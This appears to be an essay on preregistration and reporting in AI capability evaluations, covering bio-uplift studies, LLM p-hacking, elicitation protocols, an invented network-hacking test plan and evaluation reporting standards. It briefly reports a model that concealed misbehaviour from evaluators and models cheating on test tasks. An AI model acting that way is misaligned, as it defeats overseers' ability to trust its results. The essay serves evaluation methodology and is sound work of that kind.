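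Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. For example, he compared the experts doing better with GPT-4 on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent, because the same two groups did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached an accuracy score of 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 17% of the time. He chose that task after seeing the results, and the correction is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

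### Why readers can't settle which test counts

OpenAI's data support several answers, depending on which test one treats as the main one.

| Possible main test | Result |
|---|---|
| All the comparisons, with the correction | Not significant |
| Total accuracy alone | Significant, according to OpenAI's footnote |
| Number of tasks on which experts scored at least 8 for accuracy | Not significant |
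| Time taken | No sign of a benefit |

The order of measures in OpenAI's report doesn't show that accuracy was the main one, as Marcus might argue, because OpenAI wrote the report after seeing the results. It may have put accuracy first because it had always cared about accuracy most, or because accuracy showed the largest gain among experts. A critic who picks total accuracy is also choosing after reading the footnote. More data from the same study wouldn't help, because rerunning the tests can show which results are significant but not which measure OpenAI would have chosen in advance.

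Even accuracy could be scored in more than one way. Walsh (2024) explains that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. Partial credit might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

If OpenAI had named the experts' total accuracy as its primary outcome, it would have had to report a significant uplift, assuming the footnote refers to the experts. If it had named the number of high-scoring tasks instead, it could have reported a non-significant result without any dispute about the correction. Marcus recommended a larger study of experts with "a single preregistered test".

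The words "at most" are hard to justify under any of these choices. OpenAI acknowledged that the study was so small that it could detect only very large effects. If the footnote refers to the experts, the 95% interval around their 0.88-point gain could extend to about 1.9 points.

Others who repeated the verdict dropped more of its qualifications. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg report that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk, and Walsh writes that OpenAI and RAND, a research institute that ran a similar study, both concluded that chatbots gave users no advantage. OpenAI was less definite, and interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 without safeguards may help experts find dangerous information. Walsh did also report the dispute over the correction and warn readers not to treat either study as conclusive.

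### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

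The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The secondary outcomes were success on each core task and on a later task, RNA quantification. The trial also included a warm-up task. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. The table gives the results for all 153 people. The success rates for some tasks come from Active Site's own summary. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

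| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks (primary)** | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
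| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The p-value is well above 0.5 because the test was one-sided, for a benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly worse.

If Active Site hadn't named a primary outcome, it could have accurately led with either cell culture, where the AI group did 13.6 percentage points better, or the core tasks, where the AI group did 1.4 points worse. Because the plan named the primary outcome, a reader can see at once that the abstract leads with the right result.

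### Changes to the plan

Hong and colleagues disclose several changes made after they registered the trial.

| Change | When they made it |
|---|---|
| Added an easier standard for the warm-up task, so that more people could move on to the next tasks | Day 2 |
| Lowered the amount of material that a molecular cloning sample had to contain, from 5 units to 1 | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| Registered a detailed statistical analysis plan | After the trial began, before unblinding |
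| Replaced the planned z-test with Fisher's exact test | In that analysis plan |
| Lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level | After the trial ended, before unblinding |

The new threshold for virus production is the most serious change, because that task is part of the primary outcome. The researchers explain that they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold, and that they set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve. They didn't know which samples came from the AI group, so they couldn't pick a threshold that favoured one side. But they report the primary result only at the new threshold, so readers can't see how many of the nine successes depended on it.

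The change of test affects how one describes the cell culture result. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.059, just short of significance. The z-test that the researchers first registered gives about 0.042 in its simplest form, which would have been significant. (A common adjustment for small samples brings it back to 0.059.) They switched because so few people completed the harder tasks, and a z-test is unreliable with small counts. That reason doesn't apply to cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. But they switched while still blind, and the change weakened the trial's most striking result, so it doesn't look like an attempt to find an effect.

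Active Site's plans are public, so anyone can compare them with the paper. That record is much stronger than the one for Study 329, the paroxetine trial, where the company said an early analysis plan existed but never produced it.

A registered plan doesn't guarantee that the results will be published. An advisory board authorised publication of the trial, and it included one representative from each of two of the trial's funders, one of which was an industry body for AI developers. Hiding an unwelcome result would still have been awkward, because dozens of outside forecasters had already made predictions about the trial.

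### Checking the summary against the tables

The abstract gives the primary result first, with each group's success rate and the p-value. It doesn't give a confidence interval for that result, although CONSORT for Abstracts recommends one. The only interval in the abstract, 0.74 to 2.62, is for a post hoc estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely.

Hong and colleagues obtained that estimate by fitting a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because the AI group did better on most of the separate tasks. The 1.4 is the model's prediction for a further task of the same kind. The interval includes 1, and under the model the probability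 that AI helps is about 86%. The abstract describes the estimate as post hoc.

The researchers also note in the abstract that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. That count includes the warm-up, which wasn't a secondary outcome. The AI group did better on three of the four tasks that were. Neither count is strong evidence, since five fair coin flips give at least four heads 19% of the time.

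Hong and colleagues use firmer wording in the discussion, where they write that AI access "did improve cell culture performance" by reducing the time and attempts people needed. The table shows the evidence for this claim.

| Cell culture result | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all 153 people | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Success, the 128 who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |
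| Average days without success, up to day 53 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 0.02 |
| Median attempts needed | 3 | 4 | Not given |

The difference in success rates is significant only in the per-protocol analysis, which excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Excluding people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, because whether someone stays may depend on how well the work is going. That risk is small here because the groups lost similar numbers of people, 12 and 13. But a two-sided test would raise the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.05, and a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125.

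The time result is better evidence. It includes all participants, its p-value is two-sided, and the interval runs from 1 to 11 days saved. But it was exploratory under the plan and one of five planned comparisons of time. Participants also worked on several tasks at once and chose their own order, so part of the six-day difference could reflect when they turned to cell culture rather than how well they did it. In their results section, Hong and colleagues similarly treat time as a rough guide to overall efficiency. AI probably helped with cell culture, but "did improve" is too definite for this evidence.

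There is also a small gap in the opposite direction, which makes AI look less useful. The researchers write that they saw no significant time differences on other tasks, but one of their two analyses of time shows that the AI group finished the warm-up significantly sooner (p = 0.016).

The AI group also did better on 21 of 22 smaller steps within the tasks. These steps aren't independent evidence, since anyone who completes a late step has normally completed the earlier ones. The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. For virus production, the preregistered halfway mark required a score of 25%, and the two groups were nearly equal on it (13.0% with AI and 13.2% without). The step analysis required only 5%, and the AI group did better.

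Hong and colleagues did not correct across the secondary outcomes because they regarded each task as a distinct skill. OpenAI did correct for multiple comparisons, and both choices are defensible. OpenAI's headline result depended on that choice. In Active Site's trial, it affects only how one describes the cell culture result, since the primary outcome, with a p-value of 0.759, isn't significant either way.

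### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and chose a sample that would detect a difference of that size 90% of the time. The actual success rates were near 6%, so the trial had much less power than planned. They calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

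How informative the trial was depends on whether one compares success rates by ratio or by difference. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 better, which rules out the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. This gives some reassurance to policymakers who worry about large numbers of beginners becoming capable. It doesn't reassure those who worry about a few extra successes among very many people, because doubling even a tiny success rate would double the number of capable people.

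Predictions made before the results were known help show what the trial ruled out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the primary outcome. The group included experts in biosecurity and virology, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
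| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The 95% interval for the actual rate in the AI group is about 2% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high, even though the trial had low power. Without these forecasts, experts could have said afterwards that they had never expected much from AI. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

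### How others retold the result

Active Site's summary opens with the primary outcome, but after the two success rates it gives a "best estimate" that AI's effect lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range closely matches the post hoc model's interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The interval for the primary result starts much lower, at 0.24, and the summary doesn't explain the switch. The switch matters little for assessing danger, because the upper limits are close, but it obscures how weak the evidence is that AI helped at all.

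The summary also reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22. The summary probably counts only the three core tasks, which contain 17 of the 22 steps.

In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors wrote that AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on completing the core tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also reports no significant improvement but modest gains in intermediate progress. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it.

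The exception is Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The headline uses a secondary outcome and omits the comparison group, in which 55% of people succeeded without AI. The article is more careful. Its opening paragraph reports no significant improvement overall, and the primary result appears further down with its p-value. But the article gives the probability that AI helped people progress through the steps as 95% to 99%, while the paper gives 81% to 96%.

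The registered plan couldn't prevent that headline, but it lets a reader quickly see that the 69%, though a real result, wasn't the one the researchers had chosen to judge the trial by. In 2024, the headline "GPT-4 makes experts more accurate at planning biological attacks" would have been easier to defend, because nothing OpenAI published ruled out accuracy as the main outcome.

A few retellings are not enough to show how much preregistration improves coverage. Active Site also put the primary result at the top of its abstract, which may have contributed as much to the accurate accounts as preregistration did.

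### Newer evidence

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which beginners worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This doesn't contradict Active Site's result, because answering questions correctly and getting an experiment to work are different outcomes. A summary of only one of these studies could make AI look either very helpful to beginners or almost useless.

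Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analyzed participants' conversations with the models in Active Site's trial. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. They also report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If so, the trial may understate what beginners could do with current models, though better advice doesn't necessarily lead to more successful experiments.

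A repeat of the trial could test this, but one of the same size would again be too small to reliably detect a modest effect. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, the trial would need more than 400 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Researchers could instead choose a primary outcome that more people achieve, such as success in cell culture or the number of steps completed. They could legitimately base that choice on the 2025 results, as long as the new trial used new participants and they registered the outcome first.

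## Preregistration tried on language models

Repeating Active Site's trial would take hundreds of new volunteers, so nobody could secretly run it a dozen times and then register a plan for the version that worked. But a test that involves only a language model can take minutes, so a tester can try many prompts and settings, keep the ones that give the desired score, register a plan that describes them, and run the test again. The paper will then exactly match a plan dated before the published run.

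### What a date proves when testing is cheap

In a clinical trial, the date on a register entry is good evidence that the plan came before the results, because the patients' results don't exist yet. A released model can produce results at any time, so the date doesn't show what the tester had already seen when filing the plan.

Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, wrote in 2023 that they saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, draws the opposite conclusion, because when an extra run costs almost nothing, researchers can keep trying until something works, and readers won't see the failed attempts. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since it lets others rerun the final version without showing them how many versions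 came before it.

That is a good reason to want a record of the search, but the date on a plan becomes more informative only if the tester commits to a test that nobody can run yet.

### A plan for models that didn't exist

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Researchers choose their method using current models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the registered test on the first qualifying model released. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it didn't exist when they made the plan.

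Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read 100 peer reviews and labelled each as written by a human or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was 0%. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the model should pick the second day about half the time. A researcher promoting a diet would want the model to pick it more often.

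Each of the 11 configurations combined a prompt with settings. Some prompts were neutral, while others hinted at the desired answer or described the method as promising. Other configurations changed how random the model's answers were, or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration produced a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

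The first stage covered 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One gave no usable answers. Of the other 13, 11 produced a false result on the reviews under at least one configuration, and 11 did so on the diaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given them in batches of ten. A researcher who reported only the batch results could have claimed that the finding held under three settings.

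Thomas and colleagues filed their plan on 25 March 2026. They used xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later, as the confirmatory model and tested five later models as follow-up. To measure how well the protocol works, they checked whether each configuration that produced a false result also produced one with the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% | 50% |
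| Level that counts as a false result | 3% | 53% |
| Existing models with at least one false result | 11 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| False results that disappeared on the next model, all 20 models | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| The same, in the preregistered test only | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The abstract leads with the 74% and 73%, but only seven of the 67 false results behind those figures come from the preregistered test. Six of the seven disappeared, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from 49% to 97%.

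Those seven came from GPT 5.4. Thomas and colleagues disclose in a footnote that this model wasn't on the registered list of existing models. Adding it doesn't seem to have made the protocol look better, since the model released just before it, GPT 5.3 Chat, had five false results, and all five disappeared on Grok 4.20.

Luck could explain much of the food diary result. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Only two of the 184 usable results reached the 59% needed for significance at the 5% level. Configurations that reached 53% on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all usable results. In the peer reviews, by contrast, 12% of all usable results were false, but 26% of the configurations that had misled one model also misled the next, so some of them probably had a real tendency to mislead. The protocol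 removes lucky results well but protects less against a prompt that misleads most models.

The protocol still removed at least 60% of the false results when the simulated researcher chose more strategically, registering either the configuration with the highest score on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. Thomas and colleagues then resampled the diaries to create real differences of various sizes. Tests on the next model detected these about as often as tests on a second run of the same model, so the protocol didn't seem to hide true effects. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

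### What the next model can't prevent

Waiting for a new model is not enough unless the researcher also preregisters a plan. Four of the six later models gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to try different configurations could have found one.

A researcher could also file several plans privately and publish only the one that worked. If each of five independent plans has a 27% chance of success, there is a 79% chance that at least one works. Thomas and colleagues point to partial defences. The registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and another registry, OSF, makes plans public after a delay.

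Naming only one developer's models might weaken the protection too. In the main analysis, the next model came from the same developer only twice, and 7 of the 11 false results in those cases persisted. When the next model came from a different developer, 11 of 56 false results persisted. When Thomas and colleagues followed each developer's models separately, at least half of the false results disappeared for every developer, but these numbers are small as well.

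The protocol's biggest limitation for AI evaluation is that it depends on nobody having early access to the next model, but the model's developer and some outside evaluators do. A company deciding whether to release a particular model also has to test that model, not whichever comes next. The protocol suits researchers who use a model as a measuring instrument and would accept any good one. For tests of a specific model, the closest equivalent is a set of tasks that the testers haven't used before.

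### What a plan should fix

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments on how AI agents behave. Authors would fix:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, and its limits on tokens and retries
- every prompt, word for word
- the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result
- the model and prompt that grade the answers, if a model does the grading
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
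- every model and prompt in any robustness check, including those that later give unwelcome results

They would also declare how many prompts they had tried, on which models, and whether early results had shaped the hypothesis. This addresses the weakness of the date more directly than anything else in the template. Authors could still lie about their earlier tests, but they would have to do so in writing, and shared logs might expose the lie.

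Vaccaro showed how much freedom researchers have without a plan by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency to let a suggested number pull an estimate towards it. Nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 combinations. On an index where 0 means no anchoring, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as independent confirmation. Some of the range must reflect real differences between models and questions, so it doesn't measure how far one honest study would go wrong.

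Other proposals differ on when testers should commit to a plan. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues want testers to file the plan before collecting data and explain any departures in the final report. Pilot tests come after filing, so any changes they prompt would be on record. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets an earlier deadline and asks whether a verifiable plan existed before anyone built the test. A plan made that early would also cover the choice of tasks, which a plan filed just before the run can't.

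Some researchers have already used plans like these. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the prompts, pass marks and grading scripts before the real runs. Their software checks the model's version after every call and stops if it isn't the planned one. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold important medical information, includes a table that lists each registered analysis alongside the one the researchers ran. They had planned to exclude empty answers but instead scored GPT-5.2's as harmful. The table also shows that under the original rule, their first hypothesis held for only five of the six models.

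### Where a fixed plan could go wrong

Finding a model's best performance takes improvisation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls the work "part science, part craft", and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using five to 20 times more training compute would. If a plan locks in a mediocre prompt, a low score may reflect the prompt more than the model.

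An example protocol by METR (2024) for testing dangerous autonomy uses two sets of tasks. On a practice set, testers can change the prompts and tools, or train the model further, as often as they like. They then run the finished setup on test tasks they didn't use for tuning. At that stage, METR lets them correct failures caused by a faulty test, but not the model's real failures. A preregistered plan only has to specify this second stage.

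Scoring on fresh tasks guards against choosing a setup that did well by luck, but it doesn't ensure that testers try hard enough in the first stage. A developer who wanted a low danger score could stop practising early. Counting every run helps, because a low score after 40 practice setups is more reassuring than the same score after two. METR suggests asking whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result.

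In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalized content, the researchers capped the number of changes they could make and recorded every failed attempt. Such a record depends on the honesty of the people who keep it, because a developer could leave out runs it wanted to hide. Automatic logs would be harder to edit, and if an outside evaluator held the test tasks, the developer couldn't practise on them.

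Corrections during the test can also bias the score. METR tells testers to read the transcripts of runs that fell short of full marks, in case the test was at fault. Checking mainly these runs will tend to raise the score. Scoring too high is the safer error when testing for dangerous capabilities, but the same procedure would overstate the model's ability on a product benchmark.

Plans also go out of date quickly. AISI lists changes that may call for new tests after release, such as a model update, web search, a longer context window or a new agent framework built by someone else. A plan can allow for changes that the testers foresee. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, the researchers give the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it exceeds 90%, they switch to harder questions. For changes they don't foresee, they can file a dated amendment. But Active Site's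 later amendments were credible mainly because the researchers didn't yet know which samples came from the AI group. People who test a model usually see its scores as they come in, so an amendment made after the first test run is much less credible.

A fixed plan might also miss a new danger. METR expects each generation of models to reveal risks that nobody had thought of. But a plan limits only what testers can present as the planned result, so they can still investigate and report anything else. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it focused on capability but also reported, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared, that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

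Replacing a test after a bad result is riskier. METR warned in 2024 that developers who update a test after a model crosses a threshold might design the new one to give the result they want. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing the original result next to the new one and letting independent experts examine the new test.

The hardest objection to answer is that release schedules leave little time for preregistration. The 20 models in Thomas and colleagues' study came out in less than ten months, while METR designed its protocol to take a small team about a month. If every release needed a new plan, testers would rush it or copy the last one, but one plan can cover many releases as long as the test stays the same. Reusing a plan doesn't make the testing any faster, so a developer who releases a model before the test is finished should say so in the summary.

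### A plan for an invented hacking test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into small office networks without human help. It has built 90 simulated networks and reserved 60 of them for the final test. It files this plan before anyone runs the model on those 60, and keeps the details of the networks secret.

| Part of the plan | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without safeguards or human help, the model can break into fewer than 20% of networks like these |
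| Primary outcome | The share of the 60 test networks from which the model copies a marked file at least once in five attempts |
| Harness | The setup that did best on the 30 practice networks, with its prompts, tools, memory settings and token budget; the report lists every setup tried |
| Attempts | Five per network, 300 in total, all reported |
| Model version | The checkpoint chosen for release, adapted so that it doesn't refuse; the software checks the version before each attempt |
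| Cheating | If the model gets the file through a flaw in the test, the testers fix the flaw and repeat the attempt once; if it cheats again, they count a success |
| Threshold | 20%; the model counts as below it only if it breaks into six networks or fewer |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 300 attempts, whatever the score |
| Permitted changes | Before the first test attempt, any change with a date and a reason; after it, only repairs to faulty networks |

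The limit is six networks, well below 12 (20% of 60), because a model can do badly by luck. A model that could break into 20% of such networks would break into six or fewer of the 60 only 3% of the time. If the testers could run the test up to three times, on new networks each time, and stop at the first reassuring result, they would clear that model 9% of the time. This plan forbids repeats. That is simpler than METR's protocol, which allows them if testers correct for stopping early.

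The strict limit also causes false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass the test about 97% of the time, but one with a true rate of 10% would pass only 61% of the time. A developer who found that too cautious could build more networks before filing the plan.

The treatment of cheating errs towards overstating the danger. METR's estimates for Sol showed that how cheating is counted can decide the result, so researchers need to specify this in the plan before they see the scores. Someone who doesn't know the running total should decide which attempts were cheating. The report should also give the score with all cheating counted as failure.

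If somebody finds a better setup after the test, the developer must still report the planned score first, then report the new score separately. A higher score can overturn a reassuring verdict, but a lower one can't overturn a worrying verdict. This encourages people to keep looking for dangerous abilities, but it also leads to more false alarms.

The plan also needs a penalty for breaking it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies. The plan for the fourth says that any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only", and the paper applies that rule to its own results. In a danger test, a developer with bad results could use such a rule to cancel the verdict by breaking the plan. In the danger test described here, a change that the plan doesn't permit cancels only a reassuring verdict.

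The plan also fixes the sentence that must open the summary, with the score filled in.

| Result | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 networks | "Without safeguards, the model broke into [number] of 60 test networks, which is low enough to place it below our 20% threshold." |
| 7 to 17 networks | "Without safeguards, the model broke into [number] of 60 test networks, so we can't rule out that it is above our 20% threshold and will treat it as if it is." |
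| 18 to 60 networks | "Without safeguards, the model broke into [number] of 60 test networks, which places it above our 20% threshold." |
| Test unfinished, or a reassuring result after a forbidden change | "We did not complete the test as planned and can't say that the model is below our 20% threshold." |

Suppose the model breaks into nine of the 60 networks, or 15%. Without a plan, the developer could truthfully write that the model "scored 15%, below our 20% threshold". But with so few networks, the true rate could be as high as about 25%, so the plan requires the second sentence. The developer can then argue that the simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones, but readers will already have seen the result.

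## Reporting standards, outside evaluators and legal duties

The plan for the hacking test helps readers only if the developer publishes the result. After a bad result, the developer could leave the test out of its system card, and people who had never seen the plan wouldn't notice. Reporting standards, outside evaluators and laws could make such an omission harder.

### Four standards for evaluation reports

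Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers report on up to 28 points about their chemical and biological tests, from the number of questions to how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch. All of this has to be in one document. A human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count, because few readers would look for it there.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people doing the testing. An audit card describes the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested, how they tested it and what access they had. It also states who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work.

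*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting card meant to be short enough for busy developers to fill in. Each row gives a benchmark, the ability it is meant to measure, the scoring rule, the type of prompt and the score. Safety tests have their own section. Developers would display the card wherever people can get the model, including download pages and product dashboards.

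Despite its similar name, *Evaluation Cards* is mainly a website. Its software gathers published results from existing databases, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. Readers can choose a technical or plain-language view.

The table compares what the four standards require.

| Standard | A plan made beforehand | A list of all tests run | Results for every outcome | A summary that matches the full results |
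|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers say whether they had one | No | No, but they report major alternative test conditions or say they tried none | No |
| Audit Cards | No | No | No | No, but evaluators say whether anyone reviewed their work |
| EvalCards | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Optional link | No | No | Only on the website, where both views use the same data |

STREAM does the most to reveal whether developers had a plan before testing. To get full marks, they must say whether they set their score thresholds before or after the test, which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered that interpretation in advance. But because STREAM grades how openly developers report and not how well they test, a developer who set the thresholds afterward and registered nothing can still get full marks.

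None of the four would have stopped the company in the invented table from hiding its worst result. The company could have fully completed every form for bug fixing, science questions and undisguised harmful requests, and never mentioned the role-play test. Dhar and colleagues accepted this weakness. They chose not to require completeness so that smaller developers would be willing to use their card. They also warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or selectively positive, and their own card would be easy to misuse in that way.

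Developers could close much of the gap between summaries and full results by adding one page that lists every test they ran on the model and marks each as reported, withheld (with a reason) or unfinished. Readers could then see what share of the tests was reported. Leaving a test out would make the page false, as with the "only" lists that Simmons and colleagues proposed for psychology papers.

### What researchers found when they applied them

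Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 points can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Sixteen of the 23 points appeared, fully or in part, in one or more of the reports, and all three reports missed the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

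The reports covered individual tests less fully than that total suggests. For their best-covered tests, the o3 and Opus 4 reports each met 11 points at least partly, and the Gemini report met five. Each company also left out details that another included. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

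That virology test also shows how much a missing detail can matter. The model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer.

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
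| Pick every correct answer (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

o3 looks no better at virology than the model before it on OpenAI's version of the test, but it scores 9 points higher than that model on the harder version. The two versions also used slightly different questions. Someone who knew only the test's name wouldn't have known that the versions gave different results. This isn't evidence that OpenAI picked the reassuring version, because it said which format it had used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

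Reed and colleagues also redrew a chart from the Gemini report. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, and Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. They disclose that the experts' virology score comes from the harder version of the test and Gemini's from the easier one, which makes Gemini look better by comparison.

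The three graders helped write STREAM, and they admit some of the grading was subjective. They reduced the risk of error by having two people grade most tests separately and by letting the companies object. They also picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the typical report was probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades describe the problem STREAM is meant to solve but can't show whether it improves reporting. Grading the same companies' later reports would be a better test.

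Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, scoring each part of the audit card 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for the reports' limitations (1.30) and what was tested (1.25), and lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and who chose and paid them (0.15). Averages varied even within one company, from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents.

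*Evaluation Cards* is much broader, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (Its counts differ slightly between the abstract, which gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews with practitioners, and the body, which gives 101,955 and 12.) Almost all the results, 96.5%, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the answer. The researchers also looked at 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries included none of these settings, while the outsiders' included 17% of them on average.

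For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so nobody can check most published scores against a second one. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The paper gives this figure in its introduction, but only later gives a much lower one, 7.2%, which covers all pairs with more than one reporter. The two figures count different things, but someone who read only the introduction would think disagreement was more common than the broader count suggests.

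Other figures from the website reflect its databases as much as the benchmarks. The median benchmark had the equivalent of three of 28 documentation fields filled in. Much of that documentation comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. Nobody had filled in the field for a link to a preregistered plan, but that field is part of the new standard, so the lack of links doesn't show that no plans exist.

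There is less evidence about EvalCards. Dhar and colleagues made sample cards for three models and found it hard to gather consistent details. Their card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists ten results. The standard calls for a score without worked examples in the prompt, so that readers can compare models under the same conditions. Only four of the ten results include one. The card also gives a single safety score of 80.6, which combines six sets of questions. A footnote discloses this, but a model could do badly on one of the six and still score well overall.

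### Advice from governments and from Anthropic

Government AI institutes from several countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published a series of posts on good practice, and the one on disclosure came from Canada's innovation department, ISED. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default and sets five minimum disclosures:

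- why the evaluators ran the test and which uses of the model it applies to
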